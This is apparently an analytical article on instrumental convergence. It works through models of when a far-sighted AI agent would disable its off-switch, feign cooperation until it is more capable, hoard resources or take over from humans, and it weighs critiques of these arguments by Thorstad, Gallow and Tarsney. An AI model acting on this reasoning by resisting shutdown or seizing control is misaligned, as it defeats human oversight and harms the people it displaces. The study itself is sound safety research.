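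The proofs cover agents that observe the whole state and follow an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks meet neither condition. They also acknowledge that counting every rearrangement equally ignores the fact that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) therefore studied other kinds of decision-making, from optimal to random. In May 2023, a note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post on the theorems, described the post as technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. According to the note, the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

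### The price of removing a shutdown risk

The theorems count reward functions but don't measure how much a particular agent would give up to stay on. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates this for a simple case. An agent earns r at each step while it runs. While humans control it, they shut it down with probability p per step, and it earns nothing after shutdown. The agent can instead "confront" them, for example by disabling its off-switch. In the model, this always succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown. The agent takes a one-time penalty C and forgoes its usual reward for the one step that confrontation takes.

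If the agent cooperates, it is still running after t steps with probability (1−p)ᵗ, so its expected total is r/(1−γ(1−p)). If it confronts the humans at once, it gets −C now and r at every later step. The gain from confrontation is the difference:

$$\Delta = -C + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

Here γ measures only how much the agent cares about the future. The agent's chance of surviving a step is 1−p, which it can raise to 1 by confronting.

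Suppose the laboratory has a 1% chance of shutting the agent down each day. At γ = 0.9, the gain from confrontation is about −0.17r − C, so the agent cooperates even if confrontation has no extra cost. At γ = 0.99, the gain is 48.75r − C, so the agent would give up nearly 49 days' output to remove the risk. At γ = 0.999, the gain is about 908r − C, so it would give up roughly two and a half years' output.

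We can find the γ at which the agent is indifferent when C = 0. Setting Δ to zero and multiplying out gives

$$(1-\gamma)^2 = p\gamma^2, \quad\text{so}\quad \gamma^* = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{p}}$$

With p = 0.01, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.909. Saklakov writes it as (1−√p)/(1−p), which equals 1/(1+√p) because 1−p = (1−√p)(1+√p). He proves that the gain always rises with γ, so every agent above the threshold confronts and every agent below it cooperates. A positive cost moves the threshold closer to 1.

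The effective horizon at the threshold is 1 + 1/√p, which is 11 days in this example. This is much shorter than the roughly 100 days the agent can expect before shutdown, because the agent loses only one day's output by confronting. Over an effective horizon of H days, it faces a daily risk p of losing up to about H days' utility, so the expected loss is roughly pH². This reaches one day's output when H is about 1/√p.

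The threshold exists only because confrontation takes up a step. If the agent could disable the switch while still doing a full day's work, and C were zero, it would lose nothing by doing so and would gain at any γ above 0, though a very short-sighted agent would gain almost nothing.

Saklakov claims that an agent whose utility function includes no penalty for taking control will avoid shutdown for almost all reward functions. He cites Turner and colleagues, but their theorems show only that reward functions favouring shutdown don't outnumber the rest in any orbit. A sizeable minority could still favour shutdown, and in the eight-state example about 24% do.

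### Changing the assumptions

The gain from confrontation depends heavily on the assumption that confrontation always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q and the agent earns nothing after a failure. The second term of the gain is then qγr/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the gain is positive only if q is above about 51%, even when C = 0. The table shows the case where q is 50%, and the case where success is certain but a cooperative agent faces a much smaller risk of shutdown.

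| γ per day | p = 0.01, certain success | p = 0.01, 50% success | p = 0.0001, certain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.17r | −4.67r | −0.99r |
| 0.99 | 48.75r | −0.75r | −0.02r |
| 0.999 | 908r | 409r | 90r |

At γ = 0.99, either change removes the incentive. At γ = 0.999, neither change is enough alone, but together they turn the gain into a loss of about 410r. An agent that is on good terms with its operators and doubts it could defeat them may therefore have reason to cooperate, even if it cares about the next few years.

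However small the chance of success q, as long as it is above zero, and however large the finite cost C, attempting a confrontation has the higher expected total once γ is close enough to 1. As γ approaches 1, the cooperative agent's expected total approaches r/p, which is 100r when p is 1%, while the total after a successful confrontation grows without limit. With a 1% chance of success and C = 0, the attempt becomes the better choice once the effective horizon exceeds about 9,900 days, or 27 years.

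The model also implies that the agent should confront immediately or never, because the cost and the chance of success don't change over time. Saklakov acknowledges that waiting could be better if the agent were becoming more capable. A small improvement is enough. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = 0, an agent with a 60% chance of success today should wait if its chance tomorrow will be above about 60.2%. While waiting, it would behave just like an agent that never intended to confront anyone.

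Finally, shutdown has a value of zero in the model. If the agent cares about facts discovered by anyone, a replacement would make up for part of its loss. But at γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = 0, the replacement would have to find about 98% as many facts before the agent preferred to cooperate. The threshold is this high because the agent loses only a day's work by avoiding shutdown.

### Whether humans and the agent can coexist

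Saklakov then treats the humans as a second player. They choose between trusting the agent and pre-emptively shutting it down, while the agent chooses between cooperating and fighting. Both sides get a high payoff if the humans trust the agent and it cooperates, but the humans do very badly if they trust it and it fights. Saklakov concludes that there is no stable peaceful equilibrium when Δ is zero or positive, because the agent loses nothing by fighting and the humans, foreseeing this, shut it down first. Peace is possible if Δ is negative, though he describes the situation as a security dilemma in which mutual attack can also be an equilibrium.

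Saklakov's argument is informal and gives most payoffs only as "high", "moderate" or "low". It assumes that both sides are rational and know each other's incentives. Real operators would have to estimate Δ, and he observes that they might misjudge a harmless agent and shut it down.

The claim also fails when Δ is zero, at least under the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. An indifferent agent gains nothing by fighting, and the humans gain nothing by shutting down an agent that cooperates, so peace is an equilibrium, although a fragile one. When Δ is positive, the claim follows from the payoffs, because an agent the humans trust does better by fighting.

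A more serious difficulty is that Saklakov holds Δ fixed while the humans choose, even though Δ depends on p, and p depends on what the humans do. If trusting the agent means shutting it down less often, trust makes confrontation less attractive to it. With C = 0, an agent with γ = 0.99 prefers to cooperate if the risk of shutdown is below 1 in 9,801 per day. If confrontation also loses the agent ten days' output, the limit rises to about 1 in 800. But at γ = 0.999 and C = 0, the humans would have to keep the risk below about one in a million per day, so they could hardly ever shut the agent down.

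## Why a far-sighted maximiser has reason to gather resources

Staying switched on gives the fact-discovering agent more days to work, and money, energy and computers let it do more each day. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources. A standard economic model, in which someone decides how much of their wealth to spend and how much to save, shows how an incentive to accumulate resources can arise.

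### Spending now or letting the stock grow

Suppose the agent has a research fund of 1,000 units. Each unit it spends on experiments yields one fact, and whatever it leaves in the fund grows by a fraction g per day. A unit spent today is worth 1. A unit left until tomorrow becomes 1+g units, and the facts they buy have a weight of γ. Waiting is therefore better if

$$\gamma(1+g) > 1$$

If the fund grows by 3% a day (g = 0.03), an agent with γ = 0.99 waits, because 0.99 × 1.03 is 1.0197, which is more than 1. After 100 days the fund is about 19 times as large and a fact has a weight of 0.37, so the fund is worth about seven times as much to the agent as spending it on the first day. For an agent with γ = 0.95 the product is 0.9785, which is less than 1, so it spends the whole fund at once.

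Equivalently, the agent waits if its effective horizon is longer than 1 + 1/g days, which is about 34 days at 3% growth and 101 days at 1% growth.

This calculation assumes that utility is linear in spending, so the thousandth unit spent in a day buys as much as the first. In practice an agent would probably run the most promising experiments first and get less from each further unit. Economists often represent diminishing returns with logarithmic utility, where each doubling of a day's spending adds the same amount of utility. An extra unit is then worth 1/c to an agent that is already spending c that day. If the agent's plan is the best available, it can't gain by moving a little spending from day t to the next day, so

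$$\frac{1}{c_t} = \frac{\gamma(1+g)}{c_{t+1}}$$

Spending therefore changes by a factor of γ(1+g) each day. If the agent spends a fixed share s of the fund each day, the fund changes by a factor of (1−s)(1+g). Spending and the fund must then change by the same factor, so s = 1−γ. The agent spends 10% of the fund each day at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99. Econ-ARK's *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility* gives a general formula for the share, which reduces to 1−γ in the logarithmic case.

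With logarithmic utility, the growth rate doesn't affect this share, because two effects cancel exactly. Faster growth makes saving more productive, but it also makes the agent richer later, so an extra unit is worth less to it then.

| γ per day | Linear utility, g = 0.03 | Logarithmic utility: share spent each day | Logarithmic utility: fund after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Spends everything at once | 10% | 0.5 units |
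| 0.95 | Spends everything at once | 5% | 114 units |
| 0.99 | Waits | 1% | about 7,000 units |
| 0.999 | Waits | 0.1% | about 17,400 units |

With diminishing returns, the agent spends steadily instead of spending all or nothing, but the fund still grows whenever γ(1+g) is above 1. Far-sighted agents also conserve a stock that doesn't grow. QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I* gives the example of someone eating a cake a little at a time, who should eat a smaller share of what remains in each period if their discount factor is higher.

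### When waiting never ends

The agent with linear utility and γ = 0.99 always prefers to wait another day before spending the fund. If the run has a known last day, the agent waits until then and spends everything. If there is no last day, any plan to spend the fund on a particular day is worse than a plan to spend it one day later, and never spending it yields nothing. So the agent has no optimal plan, even though it discounts the future. In general, according to Econ-ARK's analysis, the model has a well-defined solution over an infinite future only if the agent is impatient enough relative to the growth rate.

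An agent that doesn't discount future rewards can postpone collecting a reward forever, even a small one. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, a one-time reward rises from ½ towards 1 the longer the agent waits, so an agent that adds up rewards without discounting always gains by waiting another step. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* considers nearly the same example and notes that an agent with a known lifespan waits until its final step. As the lifespan grows without limit, so does the wait, and the limiting policy never collects anything, although the agent could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

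*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives another example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". After s consecutive days of work, an agent can take s² days of holiday. It gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and none for work. An agent that will run for 110 days works for 10 and rests for 100. With 10,100 days, it works for 100 and rests for 10,000. With no final date, it can always earn a longer holiday by working one more day, so despite the heading, it never stops working to take one.

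The proof that a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists requires finitely many states, so these examples don't conflict with it. Here the fund and the holiday the agent has earned can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many states.

A real fund would eventually run out of good investments. Suppose its growth rate falls in a straight line from 3%, when the fund is very small, to zero at some maximum size. An agent with linear utility then saves until one more unit in the fund would add only (1−γ)/γ units of growth per day. After that, it spends each day's growth and keeps the fund at the same size. That size is a third of the maximum at γ = 0.99 and 48% at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.95 the agent never builds up a fund. Limits on growth can therefore end the postponement of spending, but the far-sighted agent still holds a large stock permanently.

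### A ceiling on utility per day

Suppose instead that the agent gets one unit of utility for each of the first six facts it finds in a day, and none for further facts. With growth of 3% a day, a fund of 206 units pays for six facts every day forever. If that income is certain, a larger fund adds no utility. A ceiling that the agent can easily afford to reach therefore removes most of its reason to get richer.

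A cap of six units of utility per day doesn't remove the reason to secure a long future, because each day of work can still add as many as six units to the total. If the agent earns all six units every day, and something ends the run with probability p after each day's work, its expected discounted total is 6/(1−γ(1−p)), where γ is the daily discount factor.

| Daily risk of the run ending | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
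|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 | 302 | 546 |
| 0.1% | 59 | 546 | 3,002 |
| 0.01% | 60 | 594 | 5,455 |
| None | 60 | 600 | 6,000 |

Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.1% is worth about 2,460 units at γ = 0.999, or more than a year of work at the ceiling, and about four units at γ = 0.9. If backup computers or guards would lower the risk, the far-sighted agent can use much more than 206 units.

*Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* identifies three main ways in which a philanthropist's savings could become worthless: an existential catastrophe, expropriation, or a change in the philanthropist's values. An AI agent's operators could likewise take back its computers, or change its utility function, which would divert its resources to other ends. These risks make saving less attractive. At g = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, an agent with linear utility stops saving if it has more than about a 1.9%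 chance each day of losing everything. But if the agent can reduce such a risk, it also has a reason to spend on protection.

Discounting limits how much protection is worth. At γ = 0.99, eliminating a remaining daily risk of 0.01% adds only about six units to the total, or one day's work. At a daily risk of p, an agent that doesn't discount has an expected total of 6/p, so each tenfold reduction in risk multiplies its total by ten, however safe it already is. Its total can therefore grow without limit even though its utility per day is capped. Utility per day is also capped, at 1, for the agent that works for ever to earn a longer holiday.

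### Taking resources from places the agent ignores

So far the fund has belonged to the agent, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, ask when an agent would take resources from a part of the world whose condition doesn't matter to it. They divide the world into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region and which of its resources to use there. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. Resources can include energy, matter and technology. The agent knows the effects of its actions and follows the best available strategy.

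In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states, whereas the agents discussed so far sum utility over time. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes the model as adding up utility over all time steps, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares define the value of a history as the value of its final state.

They call a course of action in a region a *cheap lunch* if it returns all the resources it uses and at some point yields more. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. The definition doesn't strictly cover this example, because it requires every step to return whatever the agent puts in, which rules out an initial loss.

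Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that is indifferent to a region where a cheap lunch is available. They prove that if the cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves idle, at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from the region. This is a weak result, since another optimal strategy might leave the region alone. They also prove that every optimal strategy takes resources from the region if the extra resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. This stronger result also holds for an agent that cares somewhat about the region, if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region.

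Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this incentive with a toy model they call the *Bit Universe*, in which each region is a row of cells containing 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a cell, which yields a unit of energy but leaves the cell permanently disordered. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose there are two regions, A and B, with four cells each. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in A, where every cell is 0, and doesn't care about B. If it leaves B alone, the best it can do is burn two cells in A and change the other two to 1s. If it burns all of B, it gets enough energy to change all four cells in A.

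An agent's concern for B may not help the people who live there. Suppose they like B's present pattern, 1010. An agent that gives B a very high weight will burn cells in A to turn B into 1111, while one that gives it a low enough weight will burn B's cells. In general, an agent that gives a region any positive weight leaves at most one 0 there.

Thorstad objects that the designers choose the weights and could easily give the human region a large one, so that the agent directs resources towards people. The agent would then no longer be indifferent to the human region, but this helps people only if the agent values what they want there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that it usually won't, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. As Thorstad points out, the theorems don't support that claim. They describe what an agent with the wrong goal would do, but don't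 show how likely designers are to give it one.

The proofs would also work for a discounted sum over a run of fixed length, because they rely on adding up utility across regions and not on when the agent receives it. But the discount factor γ would then affect whether the extra resources are useful. In the model, resources taken at one step become available at the next, so a myopic agent gains nothing by taking them, while a far-sighted agent can benefit from them for the rest of the run.

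### When gathering harms others

An agent can acquire some resources, such as a copy of a published proof, without leaving anyone worse off. But if it covers a field with solar panels, nobody can grow wheat there. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) expects scientific discovery and invention to be especially useful to advanced AI systems. He also expects energy and other physical resources to replace knowledge as the main limit on what these systems can do. If he is right, conflict over resources would become more likely as the systems improved.

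The physicist Frank Tipler has suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere wouldn't protect humanity, because an agent could exploit both the asteroid belt and the Earth, and would have reason to unless it would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. The living matter therefore holds only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight. If an agent with γ = 0.999 per day could capture all of this energy, it would value the future sunlight about a hundred times as much as the energy in the living matter, so it would want to keep the land.

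Tipler's argument is stronger when the agent has better uses for what it already owns. Taking over a region sacrifices little only if it uses resources that would otherwise lie idle, and in a fund that grows by 3% a day nothing is idle. Taking over a region is then worthwhile only if it returns more than 3% a day on whatever the agent puts into it. This protects regions with lower returns, but only until growth slows and those returns become attractive.

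Others have argued that powerful agents would trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite J. Storrs Hall, who expects such agents to behave ethically in order to benefit from *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain by specialising even if one of them is better at everything. But the principle concerns what each party should do with the resources it has, and the stronger party might do better by taking the other's. Suppose people give the agent two units a day to maintain their farms, but its own machines could produce 50 units a day on the same land. If a takeover were certain to succeed and had no other downside for the agent, it would bring in 48 extra units a day from tomorrow onwards. The agent would give up as many as 432 units for this at γ = 0.9, 4,752 at γ = 0.99, and nearly 48,000 at γ = 0.999. Trade is the better choice if the agent would have to give up more than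 that to take over, or if the people produce something it couldn't easily replace.

A takeover might also fail. Suppose the agent would then lose everything it has. An agent with linear utility that has W units and could seize another S should try only if its chance of success is above W/(W+S). If it has 1,000 units, it needs a chance of at least about 91% to try to seize 100 more, but only about 9% to try to seize 10,000. An agent with logarithmic utility would never take such a gamble, because the logarithm falls without limit as spending approaches zero. The danger from an agent's pursuit of resources therefore depends on how it values losses and how much it already has, as well as on γ.

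The agent may also find it hard to trade if nobody trusts it to keep its bargains. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) suggests that an agent might want to change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because other agents would then be more willing to deal with it. The gain from repeated cooperation could outweigh an agent's usual reason to keep its goals unchanged.

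## Why these incentives may fall short of a drive to take control

The agents in these calculations care only about facts or the size of a fund. Thorstad points out that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. He separates three claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, which he calls *catastrophic goal pursuit*. It holds that many agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

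Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The philosopher Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about its desires. Gallow's answer is only partly right, because a more capable agent would need less time and fail less often, which reduces many drawbacks whatever it wants. But being more capable would not make harming people it cares about any less of a drawback.

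### Scruples that patience can outweigh

Whether a far-sighted agent's scruples stop it from taking control depends on how they count towards its total utility. In the farm example, a takeover brings in 48 extra units a day from tomorrow onwards. Suppose the agent also dislikes dispossessing the farmers. It might count this as a single loss of 1,000 units, or as a loss of 50 units for every day they remain dispossessed.

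| γ per day | Gain before any scruple | Net gain if the harm costs 1,000 once | Net gain if the harm costs 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 432 | −568 | −18 |
| 0.99 | 4,752 | 3,752 | −198 |
| 0.999 | 47,952 | 46,952 | −1,998 |

If an agent counts the harm of a takeover once and the benefits every day, the harm is like the penalty C in Saklakov's model, which a patient enough agent will accept. Thorstad's bank example is therefore less reassuring for such an agent. He calls the general problem *rapid swamping*, in which an agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. But an agent's patience can't override its objection to a takeover if it counts the harm every day and the harm outweighs that day's benefits.

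Thorstad asks why we should expect misalignment this severe. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives to act on incentives towards power by default. But he allows that training them not to seek power in unintended ways may not be very hard if developers actively try. Thorstad observes that an agent could be misaligned merely by placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The danger comes from goals that outweigh everything else or give far too little weight to human disempowerment, and he finds no good argument that training will produce them. He notes that GPT-4o, asked to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, refused to infect people with tumours for research. A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of how it would act on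 its own, but it does count against the idea that advanced systems will treat every instruction as a single goal to pursue whatever the consequences.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking over

Thorstad's first objection to the theorems of Turner and colleagues is that shutdown avoidance helps to explain why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but doesn't show that an agent would try. An agent that wants to keep its options open might take resources so that people can't restrict it, but disempowering them could also close off options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. The theorems also define "power" as the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save whales or benefit humanity would seek it too.

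This objection succeeds against the theorems. Other models supply what the theorems lack, but only by assuming it. In Saklakov's model, disabling human control is the only way to remove the risk of shutdown, and in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, the agent doesn't care about the region whose resources it takes. These models show what an agent would do in such situations, but not how often the situations will arise.

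Thorstad also doubts that the threat is durable. He replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep, and calls it *Dreamland*. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, with the states relabelled. By Turner and colleagues' own reasoning, most reward functions then favour going to Dreamland.

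In the eight-state example, with independent uniform rewards and the average-reward criterion, shutdown is best for about 24% of reward functions. If we replace shutdown with a ten-state Dreamland where the agent can stay in any of the ten states, Dreamland is best for about 76%. If Dreamland has a hundred such states, it is best for about 97%.

Supporters of the theorems could accept this result, but then telling agents about Dreamland would be an easy remedy for the danger. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but he points out that it gives up the method of counting states. If an agent finds a hundred harmless states no more attractive than one, we can't use the number of states it would lose to infer that it will resist shutdown.

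The second reply is better. The fact-discovering agent would find no facts in Dreamland, however large it was, so it would resist going there just as it resists shutdown. The Dreamland example defeats arguments that count states without knowing what the agent wants, but not calculations that start from a particular utility function, such as how much the agent would give up to remove a risk of shutdown.

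Thorstad's remaining objection is that the rearranged reward functions matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. An agent in the eight-state example might assign 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of the lower and upper states on the left, 1 to each of the lower and upper states on the right, and 0 to the rest. This agent prefers to shut down. Under the average-reward criterion, shutdown is the single best choice in about 19% of the ways of rearranging these eight values, but the agent acts on the values it has.

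Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming one. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most rearrangements of the values would favour a crime, but he would be hardly any more likely to commit one. That likelihood depends on how an agent acquires its values, which Turner and colleagues' model leaves out.

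### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar try to include training in the model in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They build on Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which shows that the symmetry argument works whenever changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices.

Many different reward functions can make the same training behaviour optimal. Krakovna and Kramar call these the *training-compatible goal set*. In their example, the video game CoinRun, the coin lay at the end of every training level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both compatible with what the agent learned to do. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

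Krakovna and Kramar then place an agent in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it visited in training, and let it choose between shutting down and carrying on. If a training-compatible goal leads the agent to shut down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a new state that it can keep revisiting makes it prefer to carry on. The swap doesn't change the rewards it received in training, so the new goal is also training-compatible. If n states allow such a swap, at least n out of every n+1 training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% for nine states.

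Far-sightedness increases n. A state allows the swap if the agent's visits to it, discounted by γ, add up to more than one. Suppose the agent first reaches a state after d steps and can then stay there. The condition is

$$\frac{\gamma^{d-1}}{1-\gamma} > 1$$

At γ = 0.5, only states one step away qualify. The limit rises to 22 steps at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99, and about 6,900 at γ = 0.999.

Two assumptions favour the result. No state has a negative reward, so continuing to operate never lowers the agent's total reward. The agent also collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it collects that reward at every step for ever. The proof may also have a gap. Krakovna and Kramar assume that rearranging rewards among unseen states keeps a goal compatible with training. That may fail if the agent could have reached those states during training but didn't,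 because a large reward there might have made leaving the training area the better choice. A far-sighted agent would have had the strongest reason to leave.

The argument only partly answers Thorstad. It shows that good behaviour in training doesn't by itself rule out goals that favour avoiding shutdown. But Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training selects a goal at random from those compatible with it, which Thorstad disputes. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned an unintended goal, but it was a simple one that carried over from the training levels to the new ones, not an arbitrary set of rewards for unfamiliar states. If learned goals usually generalise in this way, we need to know which simple goals training favours. The result also again concerns only shutdown, so it doesn't answer the objection that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking over.

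### What random desires would favour

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably choose. With n options, he counts one as convergent if her probability of choosing it is above 1/n. Even by this low standard, he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

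He does find three other biases. Sia tends to prefer options that leave less to chance, to preserve her present desires, and to choose acts that give her more choices later. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague dispute the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

A small calculation shows how a bias against chance arises. Suppose Sia has three options: two that lead to known outcomes, and a coin toss between two other outcomes. We draw her utility for each outcome independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected utility of the coin toss is the average of two draws, so it is less likely to be very high. Sia picks the coin toss about 29% of the time and each certain option about 35% of the time.

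Suppose the third option instead lets her choose later between two new options. If each of these has a certain outcome, she takes the third option half the time. If each is a coin toss between two outcomes, the figure falls to about 41%. If each is spread evenly over a very large number of outcomes, it approaches 25%, which is below the one-third expected by chance. In a discussion of his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said he had no idea which of these opposing biases would be stronger in a decision of this kind.

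Gaining resources can give an agent more choices but also leave more to chance, so Gallow's result is a serious problem for anyone who infers a drive for resources from ignorance about an agent's goals. It is less informative about agents that add up one utility function over a long future. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so it would be irrational for it to hoard resources and delay the delivery. Once it has delivered the milk, it has nothing left to gain. Random desires include many goals like this, whereas the fact-discovering agent can always gain from another productive day. The reply to Gallow works for agents like the fact-discovering one, but its supporters have to show that real systems will resemble them.

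### Which kinds of power most goals favour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a more favourable view of instrumental convergence. He also starts from ignorance about the agent's goals, but he doesn't assume that it sums rewards over time. Instead, the agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function scores only the final outcome. He treats every way of assigning a given set of utilities to the outcomes as equally likely, and assumes the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

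In any position, an agent chooses among *lotteries*, each of which assigns a probability to every final outcome. Tarsney compares positions by the range of lotteries they offer and distinguishes four senses in which one position can give more power than another.

| What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it over the other |
|---|---|
| All the other's lotteries and some more | More than half the time |
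| Lotteries that extend beyond the other's in every direction | Always |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and some more | At least half the time |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, extended in every direction | More than half the time |

For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can raise the probability of any one of them to 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. In a better position, it can raise any one to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. The agent always prefers the better position because it can get more of what it wants there, whatever that is. Tarsney suggests that, with some idealisation, money, energy and computing power can have this effect. Survival fits the first row of the table if a surviving agent could always produce the same results as its destruction would by doing nothing.

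These findings conflict with Gallow's less than they seem to. Gallow agrees that Sia tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. Tarsney's results apply when one position offers more lotteries and the agent gives up nothing to reach it, but real decisions usually involve trade-offs. Tarsney accepts that options related in the ways the first two rows describe will rarely, if ever, occur in practice.

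He also proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent would choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one of them and gives the other nine equal chances. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that assigns 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest prefers the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. We can't tell which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about how its utilities are distributed.

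Tarsney calls these agents "easy to please" and "hard to please". They also differ in how much they would risk for the same increase in power. If moving to the better position in the three-outcome example carries a risk of ending up with the worst outcome, an agent that values only one of the three outcomes will accept a risk of up to 37.5%. One that is equally happy with two of them will accept only up to about 17%. An agent that adds up uncapped utility over a long future is probably hard to please, because ordinary outcomes give it only a small fraction of the total it could reach with much greater resources.

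The incompleteness matters less if an agent might gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent that maximises expected utility, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. So if future AI systems had a good chance of obtaining it, we could predict their choices more confidently. An agent might still refrain if trying meant giving up a lot or if its other prospects were already good, just as the agent with 1,000 units needs much better odds to justify seizing another 100 than seizing 10,000.

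Tarsney adds that one agent's power doesn't always come at the expense of another's. If each friend in a group would accept anyone else's choice of pizza toppings, they all have complete power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, an agent can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it.

This answers Thorstad's complaint about shutdown better than the theorems do, because near-absolute power would involve disempowering anyone whose aims conflicted with the agent's. But it doesn't answer his complaint about rearranged values. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that real AI systems will have anything close to random goals, and they may turn out to be averse to power or well aligned with human values. He also expects us to learn relatively little from the results about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for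 near-absolute power and seeking power carries great risks.

### Patience as a reason to cooperate

Caring about the future can make an agent more willing to cooperate with others. The standard illustration is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

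Now suppose the game continues for ever, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects permanently. A player who always cooperates gets 3 per round. One who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{so}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At γ = 0.3, the totals are about 4.3 and 5.4, so the threat of future punishment is too weak to deter defection. The threat is credible because once one player has switched to permanent defection, the other can do no better than defect too. But even patient players may not cooperate, because if each expects the other always to defect, defecting is the best response at any γ.

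*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with agents built from eight language models. In its donation game, a donor could pay 1 to give another agent 5. Nine agents played 36 rounds, and no pair met more than once, so agents could not repay a donor directly and could only build a reputation for generosity. After each round, the recipient sent a public message about what the donor had done. The paper proves that these messages can sustain cooperation in an endless game if γ is at least 1/5, the cost divided by the benefit.

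The researchers told the agents to maximise their own long-term reward and varied the stated discount factor. The table gives the share of rounds in which the donor cooperated.

| Model | γ = 0.1, with messages | γ = 0.5, with messages | γ = 0.99, with messages | γ = 0.99, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% |
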